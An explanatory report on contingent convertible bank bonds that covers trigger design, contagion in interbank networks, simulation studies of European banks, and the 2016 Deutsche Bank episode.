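According to Balter and colleagues, no bank had used a share-price trigger by 2015, and Flannery attributed this to the fear of ill-defined prices. Banks chose accounting ratios instead, which normally avoid the circularity because a bank calculates them from its books rather than investors' expectations. Capability thresholds for AI models avoid it too, because a model can do the same things whether or not a safety duty takes effect, but the thresholds also depend on imperfect measurement.

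A bank's accounting ratios can look healthy when the bank is not, as Citibank's did in 2008. Pennacchi and Tchistyi describe a comparison by Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, between large banks that failed or needed public help after Lehman Brothers collapsed that year and large banks that did not. The two groups' average regulatory capital ratios were almost indistinguishable, and shortly before the collapse the troubled group's average rose above the other's. Measured by the market value of their shares, the troubled banks had weakened well before then.

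American regulators had already tried accounting triggers on a large scale. A 1991 law requires them to restrict a bank's activities as its capital ratio falls through set levels, and eventually to close it, with the aim of acting before losses grow large. Prescott notes that by September 2011 the deposit insurance fund's losses on banks that failed in the crisis still came to about 12 percent of those banks' assets, or almost 24 percent without Washington Mutual. Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets, failed in September 2008 because it ran short of cash, even though it still counted as well capitalised under the rules.

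Managers are partly to blame for such misleading figures. Pennacchi and Tchistyi cite three studies that found distressed banks push up their reported ratios. Sundaresan and Wang give the example of Lehman's "Repo 105" transactions, in which the bank recorded short-term borrowing as asset sales, making its debts look smaller.

A regulator can look beyond the published accounts, but may hesitate because of political pressure or fear of raising a false alarm. When the regulator does order a conversion, investors are likely to take it as official confirmation that the bank is in trouble, so the conversion may unsettle the market it was meant to calm.

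The circularity can also return when regulators use share prices to decide whether to intervene. Suppose they will step in to strengthen a bank if its share price is low. Investors who expect this will pay more for the shares, and the higher price then suggests that the bank doesn't need help. Prescott describes two studies of this problem, including one he wrote with Philip Bond and Itay Goldstein. They find that when the intervention would raise the bank's value and the regulator has not committed to a rule in advance, there may again be no share price consistent with the regulator's response to it.

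## How can one bank's conversion cause or prevent another's?

When a bank's CoCos convert, another bank that holds them receives shares in place of the debt, which changes the holder's own share price and capital ratio. The conversion strengthens the holder if the shares are worth more than the cancelled debt and weakens it if they are worth less, perhaps enough to convert the holder's own CoCos.

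Balter and colleagues model banks in this position. Each bank has some net assets (what remains after its ordinary debts), owes a sum in CoCos, and has a share-price trigger. Other banks hold a stated fraction of its CoCos, and all debts fall due at the same time. Balter and colleagues then work out which share prices and conversions are consistent with one another.

### A loss that spreads

Suppose two banks each have one share and owe 8 in CoCos, which convert into one new share if the share price is 8 or less. That trigger is the fair threshold. Each bank holds 75 percent of the other's CoCos, and outside investors hold the rest. Each bank therefore collects from the other either 6 in cash or, if the other's CoCos convert, three quarters of a share.

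If a bank does not convert, its share price is its net assets plus what it collects, minus the 8 it pays on its CoCos. If it converts, it pays nothing on them, and its two shares split everything it has. If the two banks have net assets of 12 and 11, neither converts, and their share prices are 12 + 6 − 8 = 10 and 11 + 6 − 8 = 9.

Now suppose bad loans cut bank 1's net assets to 2.75, while bank 2's stay at 11.

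1. If bank 1 paid its CoCos in full, its share would be worth only 0.75, so it converts. Its 2.75, plus the 6 it expects from bank 2, gives two shares worth 4.375 each.
2. Bank 2 now collects three quarters of a share, worth about 3.28, instead of 6. If it still paid its own CoCos, its share price would be 6.28. That is below 8, so bank 2 converts too.
3. Bank 1 now holds shares in bank 2 instead of a claim to cash, which lowers its own price a little further. The prices settle at 4 and 7.

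This is a cascade, because bank 2 would not have converted if bank 1 had not. A cascade here requires a fairly large loss, because bank 1 converts once its net assets fall to 10, but bank 2 follows only if bank 1's net assets fall to about 7.33.

| | Value before | Value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1's original owners | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Bank 2's original owners | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Outside holders of CoCos | 4 | 2.75 | 1.25 |

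If the banks had owed each other ordinary debt, bank 1 would have paid its debt in full and had 0.75 of equity left, and its owners would have borne the whole loss of 9.25. The CoCos moved part of that loss to bank 2, which had made no bad loans, but they also left bank 1 much further from failure, with equity of 8 split between two shares instead of 0.75.

Bank 2's owners lose because the CoCos they bought have fallen in value. Their own bank's conversion helps them, leaving them with a share worth 7 instead of 6.28. Conversion at a fair threshold does not penalise owners, and below it the bondholders share the loss. The cascade therefore gives bank 2's owners a reason to be careful about whose CoCos they buy, but little reason to avoid converting. A trigger above the fair threshold does penalise owners, and one bank's conversion can then prevent another's.

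### A conversion that rescues another bank

If the trigger stays at 8 and the holdings at 75 percent, but each bank owes only 4 in CoCos, the trigger is above the fair threshold of 4. Holders therefore gain if a bond converts at a share price between 4 and 8. Each bank collects 3 in cash if the other's bond does not convert, or three quarters of a share if it does. The banks' net assets are 12.5 and 8.5.

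| Which banks convert | Bank 1's share price | Bank 2's share price | Consistent with a trigger of 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.50 | 7.50 | no, bank 2 should convert |
| Both | 9.13 | 7.67 | no, bank 1 should not convert |
| Only bank 1 | 7.75 | 10.31 | yes |
| Only bank 2 | 12.81 | 5.75 | yes |

Exactly one bank must convert, but it can be either. If bank 1 converts, bank 2 receives three quarters of a bank 1 share instead of 3 in cash. At 7.75 per share, that is worth about 5.81, which lifts bank 2's share price from 7.50 to 10.31, well above the trigger.

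Here the owners do lose if their own bank is the one that converts, by about 5 for bank 1's owners and 4.6 for bank 2's. But which bank converts depends on what investors expect, and they may expect it to be bank 1 even though it has more assets. Owners in this position might gain more by criticizing the other bank than by improving their own. A bank can still protect itself by being careful, though. If bank 1's net assets were above 13 instead of 12.5, its price could not fall to the trigger while bank 2 stayed healthy, so bank 2 would have to convert instead.

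Balter and colleagues show that one bank's conversion can even decide whether another fails, when one has a fair threshold and the other a higher trigger. Suppose bank 1 owes 8 in CoCos and bank 2 owes 4, with both triggers still at 8. Bank 1's ordinary debts exceed its assets by 3.25, and bank 2 has net assets of 13.25. If bank 2 converts, bank 1 receives shares worth 5.25, which cover its deficit. Both banks then convert and survive, with share prices of 1 and 7. If bank 2 does not convert, bank 1 collects only 3 in cash and fails. Bank 2's share is then worth 9.25 instead of 7, so its owners are better off letting bank 1 fail.

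### What the trigger level settles for a whole network

Balter and colleagues prove results for any number of banks. If every bank sets its trigger at the fair threshold, there is exactly one consistent set of share prices, no matter who holds which bank's CoCos. If every trigger is at or above the fair threshold, there is at least one such set, and sometimes several. (Their proof assumes that outside investors hold at least a tiny fraction of the CoCos.) If even one bank sets its trigger too low, no set of prices works for some asset values. The other banks cannot fix this through their own choice of triggers, because when they are all rich enough to be far from converting, the badly designed bond has the same problem it would have at a single bank.

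A regulator who only wants share prices to be well defined can therefore check the banks one at a time. To predict which conversions would lead to others, the regulator also needs to know who holds the bonds. Balter and colleagues note that regulators did not collect this information systematically.

The model covers a single settlement date, but continuous trading can remove the extra prices when there is only one bank. Balter and colleagues leave to later work whether it can do the same in a network, so it is unclear whether traders would really face a choice between two banks.

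The number of new shares also matters. If a CoCo converts into one new share, bondholders get half of the bank, so a bank that held 75 percent of the CoCos owns 37.5 percent of the issuer. If the CoCo converts into a quarter of a share, bondholders get a fifth and the same holder owns 15 percent, so later changes in the issuer's value affect the holder less. But fewer new shares mean a higher fair threshold. In the first example, a CoCo that converted into half a share would have a fair threshold of 16, and both banks would have converted before bank 1 lost anything.

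If conversion creates almost no new shares, it amounts to cancelling all CoCo debt. No losses pass between banks, but hardly anyone would buy such bonds. If conversion creates so many new shares that bondholders take over almost the whole bank, the fair threshold approaches zero. The CoCo then behaves like ordinary debt, with conversion taking the place of bankruptcy.

### How much banks hold of each other's CoCos

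Real cross-holdings are smaller than 75 percent, though estimates differ widely. Balter and colleagues put the share of European CoCos that other banks own at between 5 and 50 percent, depending on the data. In *Contingent convertible bonds*, Boermans and van Wijnbergen (2017) used detailed ownership records for European issues and found that euro-area banks owned very little directly. Most of the bonds belonged to investors outside the euro area and to investment funds in Ireland and Luxembourg. Some banks may have had indirect exposure through such funds. Feinstein and Hurd note that Basel III also discourages banks from holding each other's CoCos.

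A small holding greatly limits the damage. If bank 2 owned only 5 percent of bank 1's CoCos in the first example, it could lose at most 0.4 on them. Based on Boermans and van Wijnbergen's figures, a cascade through direct holdings looks unlikely in the euro area.

### A conversion as bad news

Trouble can also spread between banks that hold none of each other's bonds. Chan and van Wijnbergen (2014), in *Cocos, Contagion and Systemic Risk*, model a bank whose depositors may run. The bank invests their money in a long-term project that pays well if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Some depositors need their money early, and the others would rather wait unless too many people withdraw before them. The bank has promised early withdrawers a little more than they paid in and pays them in order of arrival, so it can run out of money before everyone is paid.

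Each depositor receives a private, slightly inaccurate signal about the state of the economy. Depositors who could wait withdraw if their signal falls below a cut-off. A higher cut-off means that more states of the economy lead to a run. When the signals are accurate enough, the cut-off approximately equals the probability of a run.

A regulator then inspects the bank, finds that even a successful project will pay less than everyone believed, and orders the CoCos to convert. The conversion gives the depositors no extra protection, because they already ranked ahead of the CoCo holders, but they learn from it that the bank's assets are worse than they thought. They now expect to get less by waiting, so the cut-off rises and a run becomes more likely.

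A write-down has the same effect on depositors as conversion into shares, since the two differ only in how the loss is split among those who rank behind depositors. Rabobank's design, which pays CoCo holders partly in cash, makes a run even more likely because that cash could have gone to depositors. A low trigger also does more harm than a high one when the bond converts, because depositors learn that the bank is in a worse state.

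The first bank's conversion can affect a second bank that has similar loans and no CoCos. When the second bank's depositors hear of the conversion, they infer that their own bank's loans have probably lost value too, and become more willing to withdraw. Chan and van Wijnbergen show that this can happen even if the first bank has too few depositors to be in danger of a run itself.

One measure of risk to the whole system is the product of the banks' run probabilities. For example, if a conversion raised the probability from 10 to 15 percent at each of two banks, the product would rise from 1 to 2.25 percent. The product equals the chance that both banks suffer a run only if the runs are independent, which is doubtful for banks with similar loans. The conclusion that the conversion raises risk to the system doesn't depend on independence, because each bank's own risk goes up.

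Some of this is a common shock rather than a cascade, because both banks' loans had already lost value and the conversion revealed it. The model compares a regulator who orders conversion with one who keeps the bad finding secret. If the regulator had announced the same finding about a bank without CoCos, depositors would have had the same reason to run. The model is therefore better evidence about the danger of suddenly revealing bad news than about CoCos. It also leaves out deposit insurance, which would make many real depositors less likely to run.

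But CoCos make such news harder to keep quiet, and this affects the regulator's choices. Conversion would leave the bank with more equity if it survives, but silence keeps the risk of a run lower at this bank and others like it. Chan and van Wijnbergen suggest that regulators may put off conversion for this reason. Owners who expect a delay have less to fear from the trigger, especially at a large bank whose conversion would cause widespread alarm.

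A run at the second bank could lead to a conversion there if that bank also had CoCos and had to sell assets at a loss to pay its depositors, but the model does not include this step.

There is some evidence that investors react this way. *Contingent convertibles* (Kiewiet, van Lelyveld and van Wijnbergen, 2017) finds that worries about one bank's CoCos can pull down the whole market for them, apparently because investors cannot tell the safe bonds from the risky ones. In a panic, investors tended to rely on credit ratings instead of estimating how likely each bank was to miss a payment. These results concern bond prices, so they support the idea that bad news spreads but do not show that it causes further conversions.

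### Fifty banks in two arrangements

How CoCo holdings are spread among banks can matter as much as the size of the holdings. *Contingent convertible bonds in financial networks* (Calice, Sala and Tantari, 2023) simulates 50 identical banks whose debts to one another are all CoCos. In one arrangement, the banks form a ring and each holds the CoCos of just one other. In another, every bank holds an equal share of every other bank's CoCos. One bank then suffers a loss, and the simulation follows the effects through the network.

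Each bank has 21 in liquid assets and holds 75 of other banks' CoCos. It owes 20 to creditors who must be paid first, such as staff and the tax authorities, and 75 to holders of its own CoCos. Its equity is therefore 1 and its capital ratio is 1/96, or about 1.04 percent. The preprint of *Contingent Convertible Bonds in Financial Networks* (Calice, Sala and Tantari, 2020) gives the trigger as a ratio of 0.8 percent. A bank reaches that ratio after losing only about 0.23, but would default on ordinary debt only after losing more than 1.

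The banks convert only as much debt as they need to restore the ratio. In the simulations, holders then sell the shares they receive and recover either 0.03 or 0.3 for each 1 of converted debt. The table gives the smallest loss at the first bank that affects all 50 banks.

| Type of debt | Fully connected network | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| CoCos, holders recover 0.03 | all convert at 12 | all convert at 35 |
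| CoCos, holders recover 0.3 | all convert at 17 | never, about a fifth convert at most |
| Ordinary debt | all default at 50 | all default at 50 |

Suppose the first bank in the fully connected network loses 13. Its equity absorbs 1, and the other 49 banks share the shortfall of about 12, or roughly 0.25 each. That is just over the 0.23 loss that triggers conversion, so with CoCos all 50 banks convert, and none fails. With ordinary debt, only the first bank would have defaulted, and each of the others would have lost about a quarter of its equity. In this network, general conversion therefore begins at a much smaller loss than general failure.

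For small losses, the fully connected network is safer than the ring. Under the model's equations, if the first bank loses 5 and holders recover 0.03, only that bank converts in the fully connected network, because the others each lose too little to reach their triggers. In the ring, a single neighbour bears the whole shortfall and passes most of it on, and about 15 banks convert. The study's theorem and proof give the same ranking for small losses, although a passage in the published text reverses it.

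For medium losses, the ring is safer. The fully connected network spreads the shortfall evenly, so a shortfall large enough to convert one of the other banks converts them all. In the ring, each bank absorbs a little before passing the rest on, and each holder recovers something from selling shares. With a recovery of 0.3, the loss shrinks by roughly 30 percent at every step and dies out. The same recovery helps the fully connected network much less, raising the critical loss only from 12 to 17.

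When holders recover 3% of the value of their converted debt, a large enough loss triggers conversion at every bank in both arrangements. As in the two-bank examples, one conversion can cause another only if holders receive shares worth less than the debt they gave up, because otherwise the conversion does not harm them.

Calice and colleagues call a general conversion unnecessary if the same loss would not have caused general default without CoCos. By that test, every general conversion caused by a loss between 12 and 50 in the fully connected network is unnecessary. These conversions hurt CoCo investors, who stop receiving interest even though most of the banks were in no danger of default.

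The label "unnecessary" is too broad, because CoCos are supposed to convert before a bank is close to default. A loss can also do great damage without making every bank default. In the ring with ordinary debt, a loss of 13 would make 12 banks default, so it is hard to call every conversion unnecessary when the same loss hits the ring with CoCos. The label fits the fully connected network better, because the 49 other banks there would have survived with most of their equity.

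The large gap between 12 and 50 also reflects the numbers chosen for the simulation. The banks start barely above their trigger, and each other's CoCos make up more than three quarters of their assets. Larger cross-holdings bring a bank closer to its trigger, because they add equally to its assets and debts and so lower its capital ratio. If each bank held 104 of the others' CoCos instead of 75, it would be at its trigger before any losses occurred. With ordinary debt, once cross-holdings pass a certain size, the loss that causes general default stays at 50.

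Real banks have much more equity than the simulated ones and hold far fewer of each other's CoCos, so the figures of 12, 17 and 35 are not estimates for any actual banking system. But the simulations show how a fully connected network could weaken advance discipline. A bank in such a network can convert after losing only a quarter of its equity, entirely because of another bank's mistake. Its owners could have prevented this only by keeping the bank further above the trigger or holding fewer of the other banks' bonds.

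## Do banking networks with convertible debt suffer fewer failures?

A banking network that uses CoCos could be safer than one with only ordinary debt, even if CoCos sometimes convert needlessly, because conversion does much less damage than failure. To compare the two kinds of network, economists have to work out which banks can pay their debts when each bank's ability to pay depends on the others.

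### Who can pay whom

*Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) developed the standard method for calculating what each bank in a network pays its creditors. Each bank has some outside assets, such as loans to businesses, and owes fixed sums to other banks and to outsiders. A bank pays its debts in full if it can. If it can't, it pays out everything it has, each creditor gets the same fraction of what it is owed, and shareholders get nothing. What a bank has includes what other banks pay it, so all the payments have to be calculated together.

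Suppose bank 1 has outside assets of 6 and owes 10 to bank 2. Bank 2 has outside assets of 1 and owes 5 to bank 1 and 5 to outsiders. If both pay in full, each has 11 and owes 10, so both survive. Now suppose bank 1 loses 3 of its outside assets. *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) describes the usual procedure, which starts by assuming that no bank fails.

1. If both banks paid in full, bank 1 would have 3 + 5 = 8 and owe 10, so it fails.
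2. Bank 2 would then collect at most 8 from bank 1. It would have 9 and owe 10, so it fails too.
3. Only one pair of payments is now consistent. Bank 2 pays 8, of which 4 goes to bank 1, and bank 1 pays 7.

The procedure stops when a round produces no new failures. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that there is only one under mild conditions, such as every bank owing something to outsiders.

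In the original model, a failed bank's assets keep their full value. Later versions subtract a cost of bankruptcy, which makes each failure more dangerous to the bank's creditors. Researchers still use these later versions. *Held-to-Maturity Accounting* (2026), for example, uses one to trace how shocks spread between banks.

### Why gradual conversion always gives an answer

CoCos complicate the method because the amount a bank owes depends on its financial condition. *Impact of Contingent Payments on Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Banerjee and Feinstein, 2018) illustrates the problem with an insurer that pays out because a bank is insolvent, but the payment makes the bank solvent, so the insurer owes nothing after all.

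CoCos that convert all at once can create the same kind of loop. Suppose the bank with 10 of ordinary debt and 4 of CoCos has outside assets of 11. If its total assets fall below 15.4, all the CoCos convert and their holders get 90 percent of the shares. A second bank holds all the CoCos, has no other assets, and owes the first bank 10, so it hands over whatever it collects.

- If the CoCos do not convert, the second bank collects 4 and pays it to the first, whose assets are then 15. That is below 15.4, so the CoCos should convert.
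- If they do convert, the only consistent value for the first bank's assets is 20. Its equity is then 10, the second bank's shares are worth 9, and the second bank pays over that 9. But 20 is above 15.4, so the CoCos should not have converted.

The loop arises because the CoCos jump in value at the trigger. They are worth 4 when the issuer's assets are just above 15.4, and nearly 4.9 when its assets are just below. (The trigger here depends on assets rather than the share price, so Balter and colleagues' guarantee for high triggers does not apply.)

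Feinstein and Hurd avoid the jump with gradual conversion, a design from Glasserman and Nouri. As long as the new shares are worth no more than the debt they replace (*q* is at most 1), no claim on a bank gains value when the bank's assets fall. In the example above, gradual conversion with *q* = 1 gives exactly one answer, in which about a tenth of the CoCos convert, the second bank's claim is worth about 3.94, and the first bank's assets are about 14.94.

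The same property guarantees that any network has a set of asset values that are consistent with one another. One can find them by starting with the highest possible value for every bank's assets, working out what the banks' claims on one another would be worth, and recalculating the assets. The new values can only be the same or lower. If they are lower, the claims lose value too, so the next round can only lower the asset values again. They keep falling until they settle at consistent values.

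Banerjee and Feinstein call a network "nonspeculative" when no bank benefits from another becoming poorer. They show that this condition guarantees a solution for many kinds of conditional payment. For networks that don't meet it, they propose settling claims in sequence, so that an insurance payment comes after the failure that triggers it. Siebenbrunner (2020) also found well-defined values in a network model with CoCos and bail-ins (where the authorities turn a troubled bank's debt into shares).

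Feinstein and Hurd's guarantee allows for several answers, ranging from a best case to a worst case. If bankruptcy destroys no value and outsiders hold some of every bank's ordinary debt and shares, there is just one answer. When there are several, their theorem and two-bank example use the best case, which has the fewest failures.

### Identical banks that all owe one another

If all of a bank's debt is convertible, the bank cannot fail in this model, because conversion can always reduce its debts to match its assets. It is harder to say whether making only some of the debt convertible helps.

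Feinstein and Hurd prove that convertible debt never increases the number of failures in a fully symmetric network, where the banks are identical and each owes the same amount to every other. In their model, some of the banks lose equal amounts of outside assets. These banks fail if the loss is large enough, and a still larger loss may bring down the rest. Making more debt convertible never lowers either threshold, whether banks owe the debt to one another or to outsiders. The result holds however many banks take the initial loss, so it also covers shocks that hit banks at random.

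The theorem's technical conditions are met when *q* = 1 if the trigger is no higher than the point at which equity equals debt, which is far above any trigger in use.

The proof also gives the size of the benefit when the unaffected banks are well above their triggers and no bank owns another's original shares. Making one unit of a bank's debt to outsiders convertible lets a stricken bank lose one more unit before it fails. Making one unit of its debt to other banks convertible has the same effect if only one bank is stricken. If two banks out of ten are stricken, the benefit falls to 8/9 of a unit, because each holds a ninth of the other's CoCos, which become worthless as the two banks approach failure.

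Calice and colleagues found that a modest loss could cause every bank in a fully connected network to convert its debt. This is compatible with the theorem, which is about the number of failures rather than conversions.

### Two banks that fail because of CoCos

The theorem does not extend to every network. Feinstein and Hurd's counterexample uses the two banks described earlier, with their original outside assets of 6 and 1. If all the debt is ordinary, each bank has assets of 11, owes 10, and survives.

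Part of bank 1's debt is now convertible. Its CoCos start to convert when its equity falls below its debt, and *q* is 1. Bankruptcy destroys all of a failed bank's assets.

| Share of bank 1's debt that is convertible | Bank 1's ordinary debt | Bank 2's assets if it pays bank 1 in full | Bank 1's assets in the end | Which banks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 11 | 11 | neither |
| 10% | 9 | 10.2 | 11 | neither |
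| 20% | 8 | 9.6 | 6, before it fails | both |
| 40% | 6 | 9 | 6 | bank 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 8.98 | 6 | bank 2 |

Bank 2 fails whenever about 13 percent or more of bank 1's debt is convertible. At 13 percent, conversion cancels 1.3 of the debt that bank 1 owes to bank 2 and gives bank 2 shares worth only 0.3. Bank 2 loses 1, which is all its equity, so it fails and cannot pay the 5 it owes bank 1. Bank 1 is left with 6 and still owes 8.7, so it fails too. If at least 40 percent of its debt is convertible, bank 1 owes no more than 6 after conversion and can survive bank 2's failure.

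The shares are worth so little because *q* = 1 sets their value only at the moment of conversion, when each 1 of debt is supposed to be replaced with shares worth 1. Feinstein and Hurd's formulas treat conversion as a gradual process that begins when bank 1's assets are 20 and continues as they fall. Shares that bank 2 received early in that decline would have lost most of their value by the time the assets reached 11.

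Bank 1 did not need the conversion, because it could have paid its ordinary debt in full. Just below the critical share, the conversion almost doubles the value of the original owners' stake in bank 1, from 1 to nearly 2, at bank 2's expense. Bank 2 cannot easily absorb the loss, because its claim on bank 1 is ten times its own equity.

The example depends on an extremely high trigger. Bank 1's equity is a tenth of its debt, so with a trigger of 3 percent, nothing would convert and both banks would survive. Feinstein and Hurd also tested triggers at which equity is two or five times debt, and concluded that CoCos should have low triggers wherever possible. Their conclusion conflicts with Calomiris and Herring's case for early conversion.

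### Eighty-seven European banks

To see what CoCos might do in a more realistic network, Feinstein and Hurd used data on 87 banks from the European Banking Authority's 2011 stress test. Together, the banks had outside assets of €24.4 trillion, owed €23.4 trillion to outsiders and €3.1 trillion to one another, and had about €1 trillion of equity. The data gave each bank's total debt to other banks but not who owed whom, so Feinstein and Hurd used a statistical method to generate one network that fitted the totals. They assumed that *q* was 1 and that bankruptcy destroyed half of a failed bank's assets.

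In the first test, every bank's outside assets fell by 3 percent, and failures caused by this common shock could then spread from bank to bank. With only ordinary debt, 72 of the 87 banks failed, and outsiders recovered about 51 percent of what the banks owed them. When about 1.2 percent of all debt was convertible, no bank failed and outsiders recovered 99.84 percent, counting the value of any shares they received.

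That 1.2 percent comes to roughly €320 billion of CoCos, compared with $521 billion in Avdjiev and colleagues' whole sample.

The benefit is so large partly because bankruptcy is assumed to halve the value of a failed bank's assets. The initial loss was about €0.7 trillion, less than the banks' combined equity, but outsiders lost more than €11 trillion in the network with ordinary debt, and most of that came from bankruptcy costs. If those costs were 10 to 30 percent, the range Merton and Thakor cite, losses with ordinary debt would be smaller and CoCos would have less damage to prevent.

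Making only the debt between banks convertible also worked well. Outsiders recovered up to 99.86 percent when about 11.7 percent of interbank debt, or around €360 billion, was convertible. This is surprising because Basel III discourages banks from holding each other's CoCos for fear of contagion.

Feinstein and Hurd then varied the loss from zero to 10 percent, using a trigger of 3 percent to match the Basel III minimum ratio of equity to total assets.

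| Debt that is convertible | Failures as the loss increases |
|---|---|
| None | many above a loss of 1.77% |
| All debt between banks | one bank at most up to 3.95%, many above that |
| All debt to outsiders | none |
| All debt | none |

The limit of 3.95 percent makes sense because the banks' combined equity is about 4.1 percent of their outside assets. When CoCos between banks convert, they spread losses around the network, so stronger banks' equity helps cover weaker banks' losses. But they give outside creditors no protection beyond the equity the banks already have, so once losses exceed that equity, the banks cannot all pay those creditors in full. With interbank CoCos, the banks used nearly all of that equity, whereas with ordinary debt, widespread failures began when losses had reached only about 43 percent of it. CoCos held by outsiders do add protection, because their holders absorb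 losses too.

In a third experiment, Feinstein and Hurd replaced some of the banks' debt to outsiders with debt to one another and imposed a 5 percent loss. As the banks became more closely connected, the damage grew if the interbank debt was ordinary and shrank if it was convertible. With convertible debt, only one bank failed once the researchers had replaced 18.5 percent of the outside debt, and none failed above 35.8 percent.

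Part of this improvement comes from the experiment's setup. To keep each bank's equity constant, Feinstein and Hurd reduced its outside assets as its interbank debt grew, so a 5 percent loss on those assets became smaller in euros. Based on the totals, that loss drops below the banks' combined equity when the replaced share reaches about 18.6 percent, almost exactly where the widespread failures stop. The comparison with ordinary debt is more informative, because both networks faced the same loss and only the one with convertible debt improved.

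Higher triggers reduced how much outside creditors recovered. Banks converted more debt than they needed to survive, and because the model settles everything on one date, the shares had no time to regain their value. Making more debt convertible than was needed to prevent every failure had a similar effect. When all types of debt could convert, both changes benefited the original shareholders at the bondholders' expense. Limiting CoCos to interbank debt raised shareholders' wealth only slightly, but also benefited outside creditors.

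Feinstein and Hurd conclude that regulators should explore ways to encourage interbank CoCos with gradual conversion and a trigger near 3 percent. They also call for studies of other countries and periods, and of the interest banks would have to pay on such bonds. The uncertainty about who owed whom is another reason for caution, because their two-bank example shows how much can depend on one bank's holdings. The results also don't transfer directly to existing CoCos, because most of those convert all at once.

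### Evidence from other networks

Gupta, Wang and Lu (2021), in *Addressing systemic risk using contingent convertible debt*, also found that CoCos significantly reduce the risk to the banking system. They simulated a network based on 13F filings, in which large investment managers report their holdings to American regulators. CoCos with two triggers protected the surviving banks better than CoCos with one, and a design with two classes of debt combined the advantages of both. According to Feinstein and Hurd, investors outside the banking system held all the CoCos in this study. Conversion therefore could not cause failures by weakening other banks that held the bonds, as it did in the two-bank example.

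Li, Guo and Meng (2022), in *The impact of CoCo bonds on systemic risk considering liquidity risk*, reached a more mixed conclusion. Their model includes assets that are hard to sell, so banks can affect one another through market prices as well as unpaid debts. Using 2017 data on 15 Chinese banks, they found that CoCos made the issuing banks more resilient. But when a shock was large enough to make these banks fail anyway, the failures spread widely. The European study has a similar limit at 3.95 percent, but even above that level, the network with interbank CoCos did better than the one with ordinary debt.

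These network studies leave out some ways CoCos might cause trouble before any debts fall due. In Le Quang's 2023 model, conversion depends on the market price of the CoCos themselves. Holders who expect conversion sell in a panic, and their sales can cause the crisis they feared. In Chan and van Wijnbergen's model, depositors may also run when they hear of a conversion at another bank. Either effect could offset some of the benefit the network studies find.

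Feinstein and Hurd's model and its Eisenberg–Noe foundation also take each bank's assets and debts as given before the shock. This isolates the effect of conversion, but the model cannot test advance discipline because owners cannot choose safer loans or raise more equity. If issuing CoCos leads banks to take more risk, as Fatouh and colleagues found, the European banks might lose more in a downturn that would otherwise have cost them 3 percent of their outside assets. With CoCos only between banks, a small additional loss would be enough to matter, since failures became widespread again at 3.95 percent.

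## What happened when real convertible bonds came under stress?

Europe's three best-known episodes of CoCo stress differed from the network models, in which CoCos convert because a bank's capital has fallen to the trigger. At Deutsche Bank in 2016, investors panicked about interest payments, but no bond converted. At Banco Popular in 2017 and Credit Suisse in 2023, officials wiped out the bondholders while each bank's last reported capital ratio was well above the trigger.

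| | Deutsche Bank, 2016 | Banco Popular, 2017 | Credit Suisse, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger (common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets) | 5.125% | 7% or lower | 5.125% or 7%, depending on the bond |
| Last reported ratio | 11.1% | about 10% | 14.1% |
| Who decided | the bank, which kept paying interest | European authorities | Swiss authorities |
| CoCo holders | market losses | lost everything | lost everything |
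| Shareholders | market losses | lost everything | received about 3 billion Swiss francs (CHF) |

### Deutsche Bank and the fear of a missed payment

On 28 January 2016, Deutsche Bank (2016) reported a loss of €6.8 billion for 2015, including €5.2 billion of legal costs. Its CoCos were still far from their trigger. Deutsche Bank's *AT1 SEC*, a page on the terms of two issues, gives the trigger for the notes sold in 2014 as 5.125 percent. The bank had risk-weighted assets of €397 billion, so it would have had to lose roughly another €24 billion to reach that trigger, about three and a half times its 2015 loss.

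Investors feared they would not be paid interest. A bank can skip an interest payment on Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds without defaulting, and it never has to make it up. In the European Union, it must also restrict these payments if its capital falls below the minimum plus certain buffers. That limit is well above the trigger, and in early 2016 its exact level was unclear. *Contagion in the CoCos Market* (Bologna, Miglietta and Segura, 2020) reports that regulators had only just settled which requirements counted, and investors feared a poor result in the coming stress test might count too. Deutsche Bank also had to calculate the cash available for payments under German accounting rules, which were more conservative than the international standards its large rivals used.

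On 8 February, Deutsche Bank (2016) estimated that it could pay about €1 billion toward interest on the notes, of which about €350 million was due on 30 April. After this statement, buyers were still offering only 73 to 91 percent of face value, according to the market reporter Caiger-Smith. Holders who sold at those prices took a loss, although the bank went on to pay the interest.

### How far the alarm spread

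Gleason, Bright and colleagues (2017), in *Europe's CoCos Provide a Lesson on Uncertainty*, studied how other large European banks' CoCos reacted to four Deutsche Bank press releases in February 2016. To work out how much of each price change came from investors reassessing default risk, they estimated each issuer's risk from credit default swap spreads and simulated each bond's payments 10,000 times for every pricing date. They attributed the remaining movement around the releases to uncertainty about how banks and regulators would use their discretion.

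After Deutsche Bank's 8 February statement, a portfolio of the other banks' CoCos fell by 2.0 to 2.5 percent over two days. The bank was trying to calm its own bondholders, but the statement seems to have alarmed other banks' bondholders. Some of the fall may reflect general selling, however, because the bank issued the statement after European markets had closed on a day when its shares had already fallen 9.5 percent.

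Bologna and colleagues studied a longer period and used a second episode for comparison. They modelled the daily yields of 82 CoCos from European banks other than Deutsche Bank between June 2014 and November 2016, allowing for each issuer's share return, senior bond yield, default risk and distance from the trigger. These measures should reflect any harm that Deutsche Bank's trouble did to other banks, for example through loans between them. They then tested whether the other banks' CoCos moved with Deutsche Bank's more than these measures would explain.

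| | 28 January–29 February 2016 | 12–30 September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | loss for 2015 | reported US fine of $14 billion |
| Effect on other CoCo yields when Deutsche Bank's are 1 percentage point higher | 1.23% to 4.09% higher | none detectable |
| Share of individual bonds with a statistically significant link | 80%, nearly all positive | 26%, all negative |

The first effect would be between 8 and 27 basis points on a yield of 6.5 percent. It explains 18 to 61 percent of the rise in other banks' average CoCo yield up to the peak on 11 February. The range is wide because estimates vary with the method used. Even the higher figure could be too low, since falling CoCo prices may have pulled down the share prices that the model uses to indicate each bank's health.

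The link had disappeared by September, although Deutsche Bank's senior bond yields rose above their February peak. Investors may have learned more about the bonds by then. The European Central Bank had also changed its method in July, making a forced halt to interest payments less likely. Because both changes came between the two episodes, their effects cannot be separated in the data.

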